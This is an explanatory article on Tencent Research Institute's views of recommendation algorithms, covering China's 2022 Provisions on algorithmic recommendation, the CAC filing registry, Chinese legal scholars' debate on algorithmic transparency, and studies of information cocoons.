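# Tencent Research Institute on recommendation algorithms and China's rules for them

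## The institute, the 2022 Provisions and the algorithm registry

A recommendation algorithm is software that selects, ranks or pushes content to users, such as videos in a feed, entries on a trending list or articles an app suggests. A Chinese regulation devoted to these algorithms, the Provisions on the Management of Algorithmic Recommendation in Internet Information Services ("the Provisions"), took effect on 1 March 2022. The Cyberspace Administration of China (国家互联网信息办公室, CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued it with the authorities for industry, public security and market regulation. Tencent, which runs the messaging app WeChat, must follow the Provisions. Its policy research body, Tencent Research Institute (腾讯研究院, "the institute"), writes about how companies and the state should explain, supervise and correct these algorithms.

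### A policy institute inside Tencent

The institute's dean, Si Xiao, is also a vice president of Tencent. According to a biography from the Chinese University of Hong Kong's law faculty, Si holds a doctorate in law and oversees Tencent's industry analysis and policy research on the digital economy, platform governance and frontier technology. Si edits the journal *Internet Frontiers* (互联网前沿), organised the compilation of the Digital China Index, and started Tech for Social Good (科技向善), a project on technology and society. Si writes for academic journals and newspapers such as *Guangming Daily* and *Economic Daily*, supervises students at Tsinghua and Peking universities, and sits on the council of the China Law Society.

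Those connections matter because the CAC leans on academics, think tanks and companies when it writes its rules. Sheehan (2024) explains in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* that the agency does this because it has limited technical and legal expertise on AI, despite its long experience of controlling online content. It may consult more than a hundred experts on a single regulation. A company research institute with academic standing is well placed to take part in this process.

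The institute's work on deepfakes shows how it can influence the language of regulation. In May 2020, when Chinese regulators were preparing to act on deepfakes, the institute published a report on AI-generated media. It called "deepfake" an unscientific label that stigmatised the whole technology and proposed "deep synthesis" (深度合成) instead. The institute acknowledged the dangers of fraud, misinformation and election interference, but urged governments not to rush into regulation. Tencent owned streaming platforms, a film studio and a large games business, all of which stood to gain from synthetic media. Sheehan found no use of "deep synthesis" in Chinese state media before the report. In January 2022 the CAC used the term in the title of a draft regulation.

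How the term entered the regulation remains unknown. Tencent's lobbyists may have pressed for it, or officials may have picked up a term already in circulation. Its adoption may also have disadvantaged Tencent, since the institute's broad definition covered AI-generated text and image enhancement, and the final regulation did too. Sheehan considers the report well researched and its conclusions convenient for Tencent, and sees no contradiction between the two. The institute's work on recommendation algorithms can be read the same way, though Tencent's stake there is more immediate because the Provisions apply to feeds and search functions that the company already operates.

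### What the Provisions require

Sheehan traces the Provisions to the Communist Party's worry about algorithms choosing the news. Toutiao, a ByteDance app, had become China's most popular news app by 2016 because of its personalised feed, and its founder said publicly that it needed no editor-in-chief. An algorithm now decided which stories people saw, and the party could no longer hold an editor responsible for the choice. The drafters also took up other concerns. Article 20, which covers workers whose orders and pay depend on dispatch algorithms, followed a 2020 magazine exposé about food-delivery riders.

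The final text also differs from the draft that the CAC published in August 2021. In their annotated English translation, *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*, Toner, Creemers and Webster (2022) point to new articles on older users and on anti-competitive conduct. They also record that the final text dropped the draft's ban on discriminatory or biased user tags. Article 10 now bars only tags built on unlawful or harmful information.

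The regulation covers more than its name suggests. Article 2 lists five types of algorithm: those that generate or synthesise content, push personalised content, rank and select, search and filter, or dispatch and make decisions. The list ends with "and other such" technologies, so it is not exhaustive. A search engine and a system that assigns deliveries both count as "algorithmic recommendation".

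The articles differ a good deal in legal force. The table follows the official Chinese text, the CAC's *互联网信息服务算法推荐管理规定* (2021). Its Articles 31 and 32 set out what happens after a breach.

| Article | Content | Consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Providers bear "primary responsibility" for algorithm security, with internal review systems, qualified staff and published rules | Article 31: warning and correction order, then a possible fine |
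| 11 | Providers set up human intervention and user choice, and show content that fits "mainstream values" in prominent places | Article 32: action under other laws and rules |
| 12 | Encouragement to vary content and make ranking rules more transparent and explainable | None specified |
| 16 | Providers tell users that an algorithm is at work and publish its basic principles, purpose and main mechanisms | Article 31 |
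| 17 | Providers offer a non-personalised option or an off switch, and let users choose or delete their tags | Article 31 |
| 24 | Providers of certain services file within ten working days of launch | Article 31; Article 33 for false filings |

Article 7 makes the company that provides the service responsible, whoever wrote the code. The company must have internal systems that cover much more than the algorithm itself, including ethics review, user registration, content review, data protection, fraud prevention and incident response. Article 8 also requires regular audits of models, data and results, and forbids models that lead users into addiction or excessive spending.

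Article 11 requires providers to keep people involved in the recommendation process and actively present approved content on front pages, trending lists and pop-ups. Article 14 forbids using algorithms to block information, over-recommend it or manipulate rankings to influence public opinion or evade supervision. Although they seem to conflict, the two articles together require platforms to promote official values and forbid them to manipulate their lists for their own purposes.

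Article 12 encourages (鼓励) platforms to vary their feeds by removing duplicates and spacing out similar items, and to make search, ranking and display more transparent and explainable. It does not require any of this, and neither penalty article mentions Article 12, so a platform does not breach the Provisions merely because its feed is monotonous and its rankings are obscure. Toner and colleagues translate 去重 as "de-weighting", but it means deduplication. Article 12 is also the only article that uses the word for explainability (可解释性).

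The binding duties to inform users are narrower. Article 16 requires a provider to publish basic principles "in a suitable manner", which leaves the form and much of the depth to the provider. Article 17 lets a provider choose between offering a full off switch and keeping the algorithm running with an option that ignores the user's personal characteristics, though summaries often omit this choice. If a user switches the service off, the provider must stop it at once. Article 17 also requires a provider to give an explanation, in accordance with law, when an algorithm has a major effect on a user's rights and interests. This is the closest the Provisions come to an individual right to an explanation, but they do not define "major" or specify what the explanation must contain.

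Fines under Article 31 range from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. Authorities first issue a warning or public criticism and order the provider to correct the problem. They impose a fine and suspend the service's information updates only if the provider refuses or the circumstances are serious. The fine is trivial for a company of Tencent's size, but a suspension would be more serious because a news or video feed has little to offer without updates. Article 31 does not apply where another law or administrative regulation already covers the conduct, so a provider could face a heavier penalty than the article sets.

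### How a filing works

Providers must file if their services have "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capability", a phrase the Provisions leave undefined. Liu Tianlong (2025), in *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善*, a study of the filing duty and its problems, notes that people interpret the phrase using separate CAC rules about security assessments. Much of WeChat fits the description in those rules, which list forums, chat groups, public accounts, short video, livestreams and mini-programs, along with any other service that gives the public a channel for opinion or can mobilise it for particular activities.

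The Guangzhou Industry and Information Technology Bureau's guide for companies, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, explains that to file an algorithm, a company first registers itself and can submit the algorithm only after officials have approved the company's details. The company prepares four documents: a letter of commitment, a statement of how it meets its responsibility for algorithm security, a security self-assessment, and the text it proposes to make public.

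The online form requires more information. After the first filings became news, the newsletter Pekingnology went through the user manual field by field in *What "algorithm details" Beijing asked for from Chinese tech giants*. The company enters its registration number, address and monthly active users. It describes the product and each of its functions, and states whether users must register under their real names. For the algorithm, it gives the type, name, version, launch date and field of application, with a description of up to 200 characters. It must also say whether the input data include biometric or identity information.

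In *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, Sheehan and Du (2022) read the manual as requiring companies to name every open-source and self-built dataset used to train the model, along with its source. Pekingnology read that part of the form as optional, which would mean that the regulator asks for the information but companies can leave it out. The manual gives only the titles of two further parts of the form, on the algorithm's "strategy" and on its risks and safeguards.

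Under Article 25, the CAC or its provincial counterpart has 30 working days after receiving the papers to respond. It must accept a complete filing, issue a number and publish the entry, or refuse an incomplete one and give reasons. Once the filing is accepted, the provider displays the number prominently in its app or on its website, with a link to the public entry. The provider has 10 working days to report any later change to the filed information, and 20 to cancel the filing after closing the service.

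The public gets little detail from the registry. The CAC published its first 30 entries in August 2022, some of them Tencent's. Sheehan and Du found that an entry usually ran to a single page with six short answers. The entry for the "hot search" list on Weibo, a microblogging platform, describes a formula that adds together a topic's popularity in searches, discussion and sharing, then multiplies the sum by an interaction rate. Sheehan and Du point out that an outsider could have guessed this. Douyin, the Chinese sister app of TikTok, published a fuller account, which Pekingnology translated. It lists signals the system uses, such as clicks, viewing time, likes and comments, and describes a model that predicts how likely a user is to interact with each item. It gives no weights, so a reader can't tell which signals count most.

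Sheehan and Du found no sign in the manual that officials receive the source code of registered algorithms, and further reporting supported their conclusion. None of the fields that the manual shows requires source code. Some readers had concluded that officials held the code after several news organisations reported, when the first entries appeared, that Chinese companies had given the government the details of their prized algorithms. The regulator does receive more information than the public, above all the self-assessment and whatever the company enters about its training data, but the company writes these descriptions itself. The state can also obtain information through official inspections. Article 28 obliges providers to give technical and data support during these inspections, and an inspector could use that power to learn more than the filing contains.

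### The dispute over what filing means

Chinese lawyers disagree about what kind of legal act a filing is. Liu, a graduate student in AI law at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, sets out four positions. Some scholars regard filing as effectively a permit, because an algorithm is not allowed to enter the market without it. Others treat it as official confirmation, in which the state publicly recognises that a provider has met the requirements. A third view is that the provider is simply notifying the authorities, who must accept complete papers, and remains responsible for any harm. Liu prefers to call filing a factual administrative act, meaning that officials collect and archive information without directly changing anyone's rights or duties.

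The classification of filing matters because a provider with a permit could point to official approval when something went wrong, which a provider that had merely notified the regulator could not do. The text fits the weaker readings better. Article 24 gives providers ten working days from the start of the service to file, so the algorithm is already in use when the regulator receives the papers, and Article 25 has the regulator check only whether they are complete. Liu argues that filing is not a permit but then recommends strict review and mandatory approval before launch, citing Articles 24 and 25, although neither article provides for this.

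Liu's complaints about scope and content are stronger. Because "public opinion attributes" is undefined, a company and its regulator can reasonably disagree about whether the company must file. The Guangzhou guide, for example, tells companies that anyone using recommendation technology to provide information services must file, which is broader than Article 24. The templates are also much the same for every algorithm, whatever its risk, although Article 23 calls for graded management. Liu argues that companies largely decide what the public sees because the Provisions do not specify what an entry must disclose. Liu wants regulators to grade the disclosure duty by risk, with a defined list of exemptions for state secrets, trade secrets and personal privacy.

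That last weakness looks serious because the original case for a registry was that it would help people detect tampering, which nobody could do from an entry like Weibo's. The earliest public call for a registry that Sheehan found came in 2016 from the legal scholar Liu Deliang, after a student died following bogus medical treatment that he had found through an advertisement on the search engine Baidu. Liu argued that without a registry neither the public nor regulators could know whether Baidu had tampered with its results for money.

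Sheehan and Du nonetheless defend the registry as a beginning. Before it existed, officials did not know which questions to ask. Even a skeletal record of the country's influential algorithms shows them what they don't know and gives them a structure for making further demands. China's early internet controls also looked clumsy, and the state tightened them as it learned. The obvious objection is that the CAC may not be able to use better information if it gets it. According to one press account, ByteDance employees had to explain their algorithms to CAC officials in metaphors and simplified language.

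Later events bear out the prediction, but mainly for generative AI. The permit theory describes the treatment of chatbots fairly well but fits recommendation algorithms, such as those behind video feeds, poorly. When generative AI services multiplied in 2023, regulators began to withhold acceptance of filings until they were satisfied that a model was safe, which Sheehan describes as closer to licensing than to registration. Under the Guangzhou guide, a company filing a large language model hands over test accounts, lists of blocked keywords and evaluation questions, and the model must pass technical review at provincial and then national level. For an ordinary recommendation algorithm, the guide lists only the four documents and the online form.

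### The rules and the registry in 2026

The Provisions appear to remain in force without amendment. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (Xie, Ren and Zhou, 2026), a survey of Chinese AI regulation from the law firm Han Kun, lists them as current law, effective from 2022, and mentions no amendment. In July 2026, however, the CAC invited comments on a revision of the older rules for internet information services, which Article 1 of the Provisions names as a legal basis. The draft would require providers to keep verifying users' account information, according to *Cyberspace Administration of China, Measures for the Administration of Internet Information Services* (Mok, 2026). The CAC has also added narrower measures, including a trial "negative list" of algorithm practices on delivery, ride-hailing and shopping platforms, which Xinhua's *China pledges to step up algorithm governance on lifestyle service platforms*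 (2026) dates to January.

On 9 November 2026 the CAC opened a single filing system for generative AI, algorithms, deep synthesis and blockchain services and shut down the old algorithm filing system, according to its *关于互联网新技术新应用信息服务备案系统上线的通告* (2026). Article 24 of the 2022 Provisions still directs providers to the old system by name.

The registry's size is harder to state because the CAC reports by category. Liu counts 940 deep synthesis algorithms on file by April 2024, after five published batches. The CAC had issued nineteen batches by 30 October 2026, according to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Published Fifth CAC Domestic Deep Synthesis Service Algorithm Filing List*. For generative AI, the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) gives 1,245 filed services by the end of October, plus 955 applications that build on a model already on file and need only a simpler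 registration. Adding these figures would count some products twice, since a generative service able to influence public opinion must also file its algorithm. None of the figures shows how many feeds, rankings and search functions are on file, and neither of the CAC's November notices gives that number.

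## Transparency, explainability and accountability in the institute's writing

A registry entry gives the public a short description of an algorithm. How much that helps depends on transparency, explainability and accountability, which are easily confused. Transparency means disclosing what an algorithm is for and how it works to users, the public or a regulator. Explainability is how well people can understand why a system produced a given output. Accountability is the duty to answer for an algorithm's effects, correct them and bear penalties.

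A video app is transparent about its feed if it publishes the principles behind it, such as ranking videos by how likely each user is to watch, like or share them. Suppose a user who is trying to give up gambling gets a run of betting videos and asks why. If the engineers can list the signals the system uses but can't say which of them put those videos at the top, they have failed to explain the recommendation. The company may still have to answer for the harm. In 2017 the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body for computer scientists, issued seven principles, including that organisations should be accountable for their algorithms' decisions even when they can't explain how the algorithms reached them.

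The Provisions require accountability and basic disclosure, but only encourage fuller transparency and explainability. In *算法透明层次论* ("The layers of algorithmic transparency"), An Jincheng (2023), a lecturer at China University of Political Science and Law, points out that the August 2021 draft of the Provisions made transparency mandatory, as did guidance that the CAC and other departments issued that September. An takes the change from requiring transparency to encouraging it as a sign that the drafters were unsure how strict to be.

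Users can also turn to Article 24 of the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021, which requires automated decisions based on personal information to be transparent. Like Article 17 of the Provisions, it provides for an explanation when a decision has a major effect. An considers Article 24 too general to settle the important questions. The user in the example would first have to show that a run of betting videos counts as a "major" effect.

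### From the 2022 report to the 2025 articles

On 21 January 2022, less than six weeks before the Provisions took effect, the institute posted a report under the heading *腾讯发布国内首份可解释 AI 报告* (2022), or "Tencent releases the country's first explainable AI report". The subtitle describes it as a detailed account of the ideas and practice of opening the algorithmic black box. Because the heading attributes the report to Tencent, the report is a company statement as well as institute research.

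The institute and Tencent AI Lab also organised a forum together on 3 March 2022, two days after the Provisions took effect. According to the programme published by 机器之心 (2022), a Chinese technology news outlet, Wang Huanchao of the institute and Wu Bingzhe of the laboratory were to present Tencent's work on trustworthy AI. Cao Jianfeng, a senior researcher at the institute, was to moderate a discussion whose topics included the state of explainable AI, its difficulties and its legal requirements. The panel included computer scientists and Zhang Jiyu, who headed a Renmin University institute on law and technology.

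A heading and a programme are not enough to establish what Tencent or the institute wanted from regulators in 2022. It is also unclear whether Cao, Wang or Si Xiao has published signed commentary on the Provisions or the registry, and the institute's general interest in explainability is not a position on either.

The institute set out more of its reasoning in 2025, in a June article on interpretability, the study of how a model's inner workings lead to its outputs, and a November article on transparency. The argument has four premises:

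- Governing AI requires being able to see it.
- Disclosure need not be complete to be useful.
- Legal duties imposed too early may deter experiment.
- A company should be judged on whether it discloses and corrects problems, not on every breach of its own published rules.

The November article draws on a talk by Alan Chan, a researcher on AI governance, but Chan did not write it. Because it concerns developers that publish safety rules for AI models, and platforms that rank videos face different questions, its premises need testing before anyone applies them to recommendation algorithms. Most of the material for that test comes from two Chinese legal scholars, who both wrote before 2025 and were not responding to the institute. An defends transparency, while Shen Weiwei (2019), who taught at the same university, attacks it in *算法透明原则的迷思* ("The myth of the algorithmic transparency principle").

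### Does governing an algorithm require seeing it?

Shen argues that in most cases it does not. Shen uses "transparency" to mean a duty, imposed before any harm occurs, to disclose an algorithm's source code, input data and results. The American legal scholar Frank Pasquale uses the word more broadly, to include analysis and audits. Shen rejects that usage because it makes transparency hard to distinguish from other kinds of regulation.

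Shen mainly argues that people may not understand what a company discloses. Judges, officials and ordinary users cannot read code, and experts who help them add expense and the possibility of error. Even engineers can struggle to explain a complex program, because they usually divide it into modules and explain each one, but the modules can interact in ways that nobody predicted. Machine learning systems are even harder to explain because they keep changing. An advertising algorithm adjusts its next choice according to whether the user clicked on the last one, so a description of it is out of date almost at once. The engineers who built AlphaGo, the program that defeated the world's best Go players, were amateurs at the game and could not have explained every move. A company can also hide important material by disclosing it among masses of irrelevant data.

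Understanding a program does not guarantee that anyone will spot its faults. Shen cites Heartbleed, a security flaw that went unnoticed for two years in software whose source code anyone could read. The example proves less than Shen wants, because it shows only that openness can fail, not that anyone would have found the flaw sooner if the code had been secret.

Shen also cites the two crashes of Boeing's 737 Max as evidence that transparency cannot prevent algorithmic failure, because software interacts with conditions that its designers cannot fully foresee. An uses the same crashes to argue for transparency, because the pilots' manual did not mention the automatic system that caused them. An's reading is better. The pilots did not know that the system existed, so the crashes cannot show that telling them would have been useless.

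An also argues that Shen's technical objection is outdated, because researchers have developed methods for explaining systems that once looked opaque, including ones that keep learning. An divides these explanations by audience. Model-centred explanations describe the system's overall logic, settings and weights, which matter most to regulators and auditors. User-centred explanations cover a single result and the data behind it.

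Recommendation provides one of An's examples. A common technique, matrix factorisation, starts from a table of users and items in which most of the ratings are missing. The system gives each user and each item a short list of numbers, called latent factors. To predict a rating it multiplies each of the user's numbers by the matching number for the item and adds up the products:

predicted rating = (u₁ × v₁) + (u₂ × v₂) + … + (uₖ × vₖ)

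Here the u's belong to the user, the v's to the item, and k is the number of factors. The prediction may be accurate, but the factors have no names, so "your third factor matched this film's" doesn't explain the recommendation. Researchers have therefore tied the factors to features that people recognise, such as product qualities that reviewers praise or criticise, so that the system can display an explanation in words.

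A counterfactual explanation accounts for a single result without explaining the whole model. The investigator changes one part of the input and checks whether the output changes. In the gambling example, an engineer could remove the user's last three views from the record and run the ranking again. If the betting videos disappeared, the user would know that those views had led to the recommendations, and perhaps how to prevent a recurrence.

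These methods weaken Shen's claim that disclosure rarely leads to understanding, but they do not remove the difficulty. An acknowledges that explanations of the most opaque models simulate or approximate the model's reasoning, so an explanation can be wrong in the case a user asks about. An also remarks that understandable models are far more widely used than opaque ones, but this may not be true of the largest feeds, where a company may have good commercial reasons to choose an opaque one.

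The institute's first premise still holds in a weaker form. Someone has to be able to examine an algorithm's behaviour, though not necessarily by reading its source code.

### How much a company should disclose

Shen and the institute are closer on the second premise, that disclosure need not be complete, than their general positions suggest. Much of Shen's case against transparency is directed at full disclosure. For example, an airport that published its rule for choosing passengers for extra searches would help attackers avoid being searched. The data behind a credit decision may include other people's private information, and the lender will often claim that its program is a trade secret.

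Search engines are the closest comparison to feeds. Google once published the criteria behind PageRank, its early method for ranking web pages. Operators of advertising sites, phishing sites and content farms, which mass-produce low-quality articles on popular subjects, used them to raise their pages in the results. Google then gradually disclosed less. Shen concludes that secrecy came to protect the quality of the results. People who make videos for a living have a similar incentive to study a feed, so a platform has reason to withhold the exact weights its algorithm uses. That reason does not apply to the system's purpose or the kinds of data it uses, because knowing those would help a spammer very little.

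Shen accepts that full disclosure is sometimes safe. For example, publishing a voting machine's program would not let voters manipulate the count, and technical safeguards could limit the added risk of hacking.

The harder problem with partial disclosure is that companies can choose what to leave out. An registered on the CAC's filing system and found that, as of December 2022, companies had to enter information about themselves and basic facts about the algorithm. The fields for the model and for the training datasets and their sources were optional, and leaving them blank did not affect a company's filing. That supports Pekingnology's reading of the manual over Sheehan and Du's. An approves of the arrangement because models differ too much for a single form, but it lets companies omit the information that an outsider would find hardest to guess.

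Readers of a published description also have to trust that the company uses the system it describes. Shen takes this point from the computer scientist Joshua Kroll and colleagues: a traveller picked out for a search may wonder whether the published rule selected them or an officer chose them on a whim. Similarly, a user who reads that a feed ranks videos by predicted interest cannot check whether staff have promoted some by hand.

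Shen briefly mentions that Kroll and colleagues propose technical remedies. One is a cryptographic commitment, in which the company fixes its rule in advance and publishes a code derived from it. The code does not reveal the rule, but an inspector who later receives the rule can confirm that it matches. Another is a zero-knowledge proof, which lets a company prove that a decision followed the committed rule while keeping the rule secret. These tools would make the institute's second premise much stronger, because the public could verify part of what it was not allowed to see. They would be harder to apply to a feed whose model changes constantly, since the company would have to make a new commitment for every version.

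### When a duty should bind

The institute's third premise is that imposing a legal duty too early may deter experimentation. An agrees that some duties should be soft, but decides which ones based on each duty's purpose and whether it depends on technical detail.

An says that some uses of transparency are instrumental, such as providing evidence in a lawsuit or helping engineers improve a model. Shen can propose replacing transparency with accountability because another tool might do those jobs equally well. An argues that transparency also has value in itself. Borrowers who do not know how a bank's system judged them cannot adapt and try again. People who understand roughly how a system works can decide whether to rely on it, and are harder to manipulate. An adds that companies behave better when they know that others are watching. In An's view, duties that serve these ends deserve more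 force than duties that serve only instrumental ones.

Applied to Chinese law, the scheme produces three layers.

| Layer | Duties | What the company may decide | How the law would enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible | Preferring models that people can understand (Article 12); publishing source code | Whether to comply at all | The company must give reasons if it declines |
| Neutral | Explaining decisions to users; filing; impact assessments; audits | Which technical details to provide | Fixed procedures, with penalties or court review |
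| Rigid | Telling people that an algorithm is at work (Article 16) | Nothing | Fines, and heavier liability that An proposes |

An bases the neutral layer on company law. A shareholder in a Chinese company may ask to inspect its accounts, and the company must reply within 15 days and justify any refusal. Under An's proposal, a user could likewise ask why a system produced a result or what would have changed it, and the company would normally have to answer. It could refuse to explain the whole model if it gave its reasons, and a court would settle any dispute.

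An considers the present fines for the rigid layer too small. If an official body uses an algorithm without telling the people affected, An thinks they should be able to have the decision annulled. If a company fails to tell its customers, An would treat the omission as a product defect, with punitive damages if the company knew of the risk.

Applied to this scheme, the institute's third premise is persuasive for some duties and weak for others. A law that required every platform to use an easily understood model could stop engineers from trying better ones, and An opposes such a law on similar grounds. New York City considered making its agencies publish the source code of systems that impose penalties, but dropped the idea after strong opposition. Telling users that an algorithm selects their videos, by contrast, restricts no experiment, so the premise gives no reason to delay that duty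 or leave it weak.

An's classification has a gap, because Article 16 requires a description of an algorithm's main mechanisms as well as notice. That description involves technical detail, so by An's test this part of the article belongs in the neutral layer. Chinese regulators would then have to specify a procedure for it, and the Provisions do not contain one.

Companies sometimes explain their algorithms without being forced to. An mentions that ByteDance had one of its algorithm architects publicly describe Toutiao's recommendation system. This gives the institute's position some support, since a voluntary account can be more informative than a registry entry, although the company also chose what to leave out.

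### What a company should answer for

The fourth premise, that a company should be judged on disclosure and correction, has some merit. If regulators punished every departure from a company's published rules, its lawyers would write rules too vague to break. Article 31 of the Provisions likewise puts correction before fines in ordinary cases, but it enforces duties written by the state, while the institute's premise concerns rules a company writes for itself. A company could set itself a low standard, meet it fully and still do harm.

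Shen would have regulators begin with the harm, asking whether an algorithm had discriminated against someone, and leave the source code to engineers. The model is the American response to peer-to-peer file sharing, which let people copy music and films directly from one another's computers. Courts at first considered whether a service ran through a central server. By the Grokster case of 2005, they had set that technical distinction aside and were asking whether the company had contributed to copyright infringement. Shen draws on the legal scholar Jack Balkin, who argues that lawyers should study how people use a technology and how it changes relations between them, rather than its essential nature.

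Shen also argues that prevention makes sense when it costs less than the harm it prevents, but that transparency is expensive and unreliable, and more so as machine learning advances. It is easier to establish what an algorithm did than to predict what it will do. Shen admits to offering no detailed calculation.

The comparison with file sharing overlooks an important difference in evidence. A record company can find an illegal copy of its song and show it to a judge, but someone whose feed has stopped showing them certain news has no such evidence and may never notice. Accountability after the fact requires the injured person to know about the injury and trace its cause, and with feeds both are often difficult without some disclosure beforehand. Shen allows transparency a supporting role in establishing facts, as Watson to accountability's Holmes, but recommendation algorithms would require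 that support in a great many cases.

An makes a related point about the delivery platform Meituan, whose system for setting delivery times put riders under dangerous pressure. An thinks it would have been hard for a legal claim against the algorithm to meet the conditions for liability. Meituan instead disclosed how the system worked and changed it to protect its reputation, which An counts as a success for transparency. This is the kind of response the institute favours, but it came after journalists had exposed the problem in a 2020 magazine article, which also lay behind Article 20 of the Provisions.

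The institute's standard therefore works only if somebody outside the company can discover what the company has failed to disclose. Under the ACM's principles, organisations should record their models, data and decisions so that a regulator or an independent auditor can examine them later. Shen classes audits as regulation after the fact, while An counts them as transparency, so part of their disagreement is about the label. Either way, a company has to start keeping the records before anything goes wrong. A platform that kept no record of why it showed the betting videos could apologise and adjust its feed, but neither the user nor a regulator could tell whether it had corrected the cause.

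## Information cocoons and the institute's alternative

A company can fully explain its feed and still show a user the same few subjects every day. Chinese critics call the result an information cocoon (信息茧房). The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein introduced the term in the 2006 book *Infotopia*, warning that people who can choose everything they read will choose what pleases them and end up cut off from everything else. Sunstein was thinking of American politics, where supporters of opposing parties might stop reading each other's arguments.

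Two related concepts are the echo chamber and the filter bubble. In an echo chamber, another of Sunstein's ideas, like-minded people talk mainly to one another and their opinions harden. In a filter bubble, a term from the American activist Eli Pariser, software screens out unfamiliar material without the user's knowledge. *算法中选择的同化与异化* (Liu Qiang and Zhao Xi, 2021), a review of more than 300 foreign papers, separates the three by what drives them: individual choice in the cocoon, the algorithm in the bubble and group pressure in the chamber. A football fan who subscribes only to football channels builds a cocoon. The fan is in a filter bubble if an app stops offering anything else, and in an echo chamber if members of a supporters' forum goad one another into hating a rival club.

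Chinese writers rarely keep to this division. In *信息与茧房*, Liu Qiang, Wan Bowen and Yu Han (2024) counted 532 articles on cocoons in China's main academic database by November 2020 and two in Web of Science, and found that Chinese research mostly treated algorithms as the cause. The word now covers any narrowing of information that results from repeated exposure to similar content. Whether algorithms cause cocoons therefore depends partly on the definition, since under Sunstein's a person could form one without an algorithm, for example by subscribing to a newspaper.

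### Wang Huanchao's essay and the beehive

In an August 2025 essay for the institute, Wang Huanchao disputes the case against algorithms, mainly on the grounds that no convincing study proves they cause information cocoons. Wang adds that people had fewer sources of information before algorithms, that users can choose other products, and that human preference is partly to blame. Wang also objects to the term "information cocoon" itself, arguing that a purely negative concept improves nothing.

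The institute's alternative to the information cocoon is the "information beehive", a diverse, transparent and collaborative information system. The image is of many bees bringing things back from outside, rather than one creature sealed in a cocoon it made. Platforms, media organisations and users share the work. Platforms, for example, should remove duplicates and disperse similar items.

Tencent runs some of the feeds in question, so spreading the blame suits it, but academics had made much of the same case earlier. Yu Guoming, a communication scholar at Beijing Normal University, published an article with Qu Hui in 2020 on the "misreading" of the cocoon and the necessity of algorithmic recommendation. In *算法即媒介* (2022), Yu complained that research on algorithms was insular and limited to a narrow set of topics. Liu Qiang and Zhao think that Chinese scholars have mistaken a hypothesis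 for a theory. They compare the result to the old "magic bullet" view of broadcasting, in which media messages immediately affected a passive audience. According to Zhu and Li's *A Review of Information Cocoon Research* (2021), some experts go further and call the cocoon a pseudo-concept.

Other scholars accept that cocoons exist and see the user as the main cause. In *用户视角下信息茧房的成因分析*, Ren Qiuju, Zhao Xin and Han Yi (2021) conclude that individual cognition dominates and technology acts as a catalyst, though they base this on conceptual analysis rather than user data. Yu and Fang Keren found in 2019 that algorithms are not a necessary condition for a cocoon, but algorithms could still be a major cause without being a necessary one.

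Wang Huanchao is right that people have more sources than in the past, but what they learn also depends on what reaches them. A newspaper reader in the 1980s had few titles to choose from, but each showed all its buyers foreign news, sport and politics. Even so, in a 2010 study that Liu Qiang and Zhao cite, the economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro found that online news audiences in the United States were more divided by ideology than most offline ones, but less so than people's face-to-face contacts with neighbours, colleagues and family.

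The freedom to switch products helps some people more than others, because those most likely to be in an echo chamber are also the least likely to look for an alternative. A 2018 study of British internet users by Elizabeth Dubois and Grant Blank, also in Liu Qiang and Zhao's review, found that the people most likely to be in an echo chamber neither cared about politics nor used a variety of media.

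### Do algorithms narrow what people see?

A Tsinghua University team addressed this question in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023. The researchers measured the variety of what people saw on video and news services by its entropy, a number that is high when someone's attention is spread evenly over many topics. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares that go to each topic, then

entropy = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + pₙ log pₙ)

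With natural logarithms, a user who divides their time equally among four topics scores 1.39. If one topic takes 70% and the others 10% each, the score drops to 0.94, and a user who sees only one topic scores zero.

Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua team reaches milestone in complex socio-technical system* reports that entropy fell for more than 57% of active users over a year. The university treats this as a sign of how severe cocoons are, but the figure is hard to interpret. If people's habits drifted at random, entropy would fall for about half of them in any year, and the 57% includes people whose entropy barely changed. The researchers also had no comparison group that used the same services without recommendations. The size of the dataset is unclear too. The same source gives 570 million users, while Tsinghua University's *How do we get stuck in dead ends on online information platforms?*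 gives more than 500 million records, which seems likelier.

The team's mathematical model contributes more to the argument about causes. Its simulated users move towards a cocoon because the algorithm matches new items to what they have already seen, and positive feedback strengthens the match. Negative feedback and random exploration counteract this. Depending on the balance, the system settles into diversity, a partial cocoon or a deep one. The model explains how an algorithm could produce a cocoon, but it does not establish how often that happens.

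In *Information cocoons in online navigation*, Hou, Pan and colleagues (2023) defined a cocoon as a set of items on a website in which a reader can get from any item to any other by following "recommended" links, but no such link leads out of the set. They found 96 cocoons among 7,730 articles on the website of the journal *Science*, 79 among 59,479 articles in *PNAS*, and 1,181 among 119,636 Kindle books on Amazon.

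They then simulated a reader who clicks on recommendations at random, as many times as there are items. If the links were random, the reader would see about 63% of the items. On the three real sites, the reader saw less than 1%, and about 95% of the visits were to items in cocoons, which contained at most 9% of all items. To test whether popular items caused this by attracting most of the traffic, Hou and colleagues shuffled the links while keeping the number of recommendations each item received. The cocoons disappeared, and the reader again saw about 63% of the items.

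The real sites did not reveal their algorithms, so the researchers also built networks from user data on four services, including the games shop Steam and the film site MovieLens. When they linked each item to those most similar to it, cocoons appeared in every network and the simulated reader saw less than 0.1% of the items. A common recommendation rule can therefore create dead ends by itself, but the experiment does not show that people stay in them, because the simulated reader never presses the back button, types a search or closes the page.

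Kayla Guangrui Li, in *The Filter Bubble Effect of Algorithmic Ranking on Social Media*, studied real users of two microblogging services, Sina Weibo and Tencent Weibo. Li used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change among users who received algorithmic ranking with the change over the same period among those who did not. This removes the influence of anything that affected both groups equally. Users' interests narrowed after ranking began, and the effect grew over time. They also wrote and reposted less.

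Li's result is the most direct evidence against Wang Huanchao's claim, and it draws partly on a Tencent product. But it depends on the assumption that the two groups would otherwise have changed in parallel. Li's summary gives the direction of the effects but not their size, so readers cannot tell whether the narrowing was large enough to matter.

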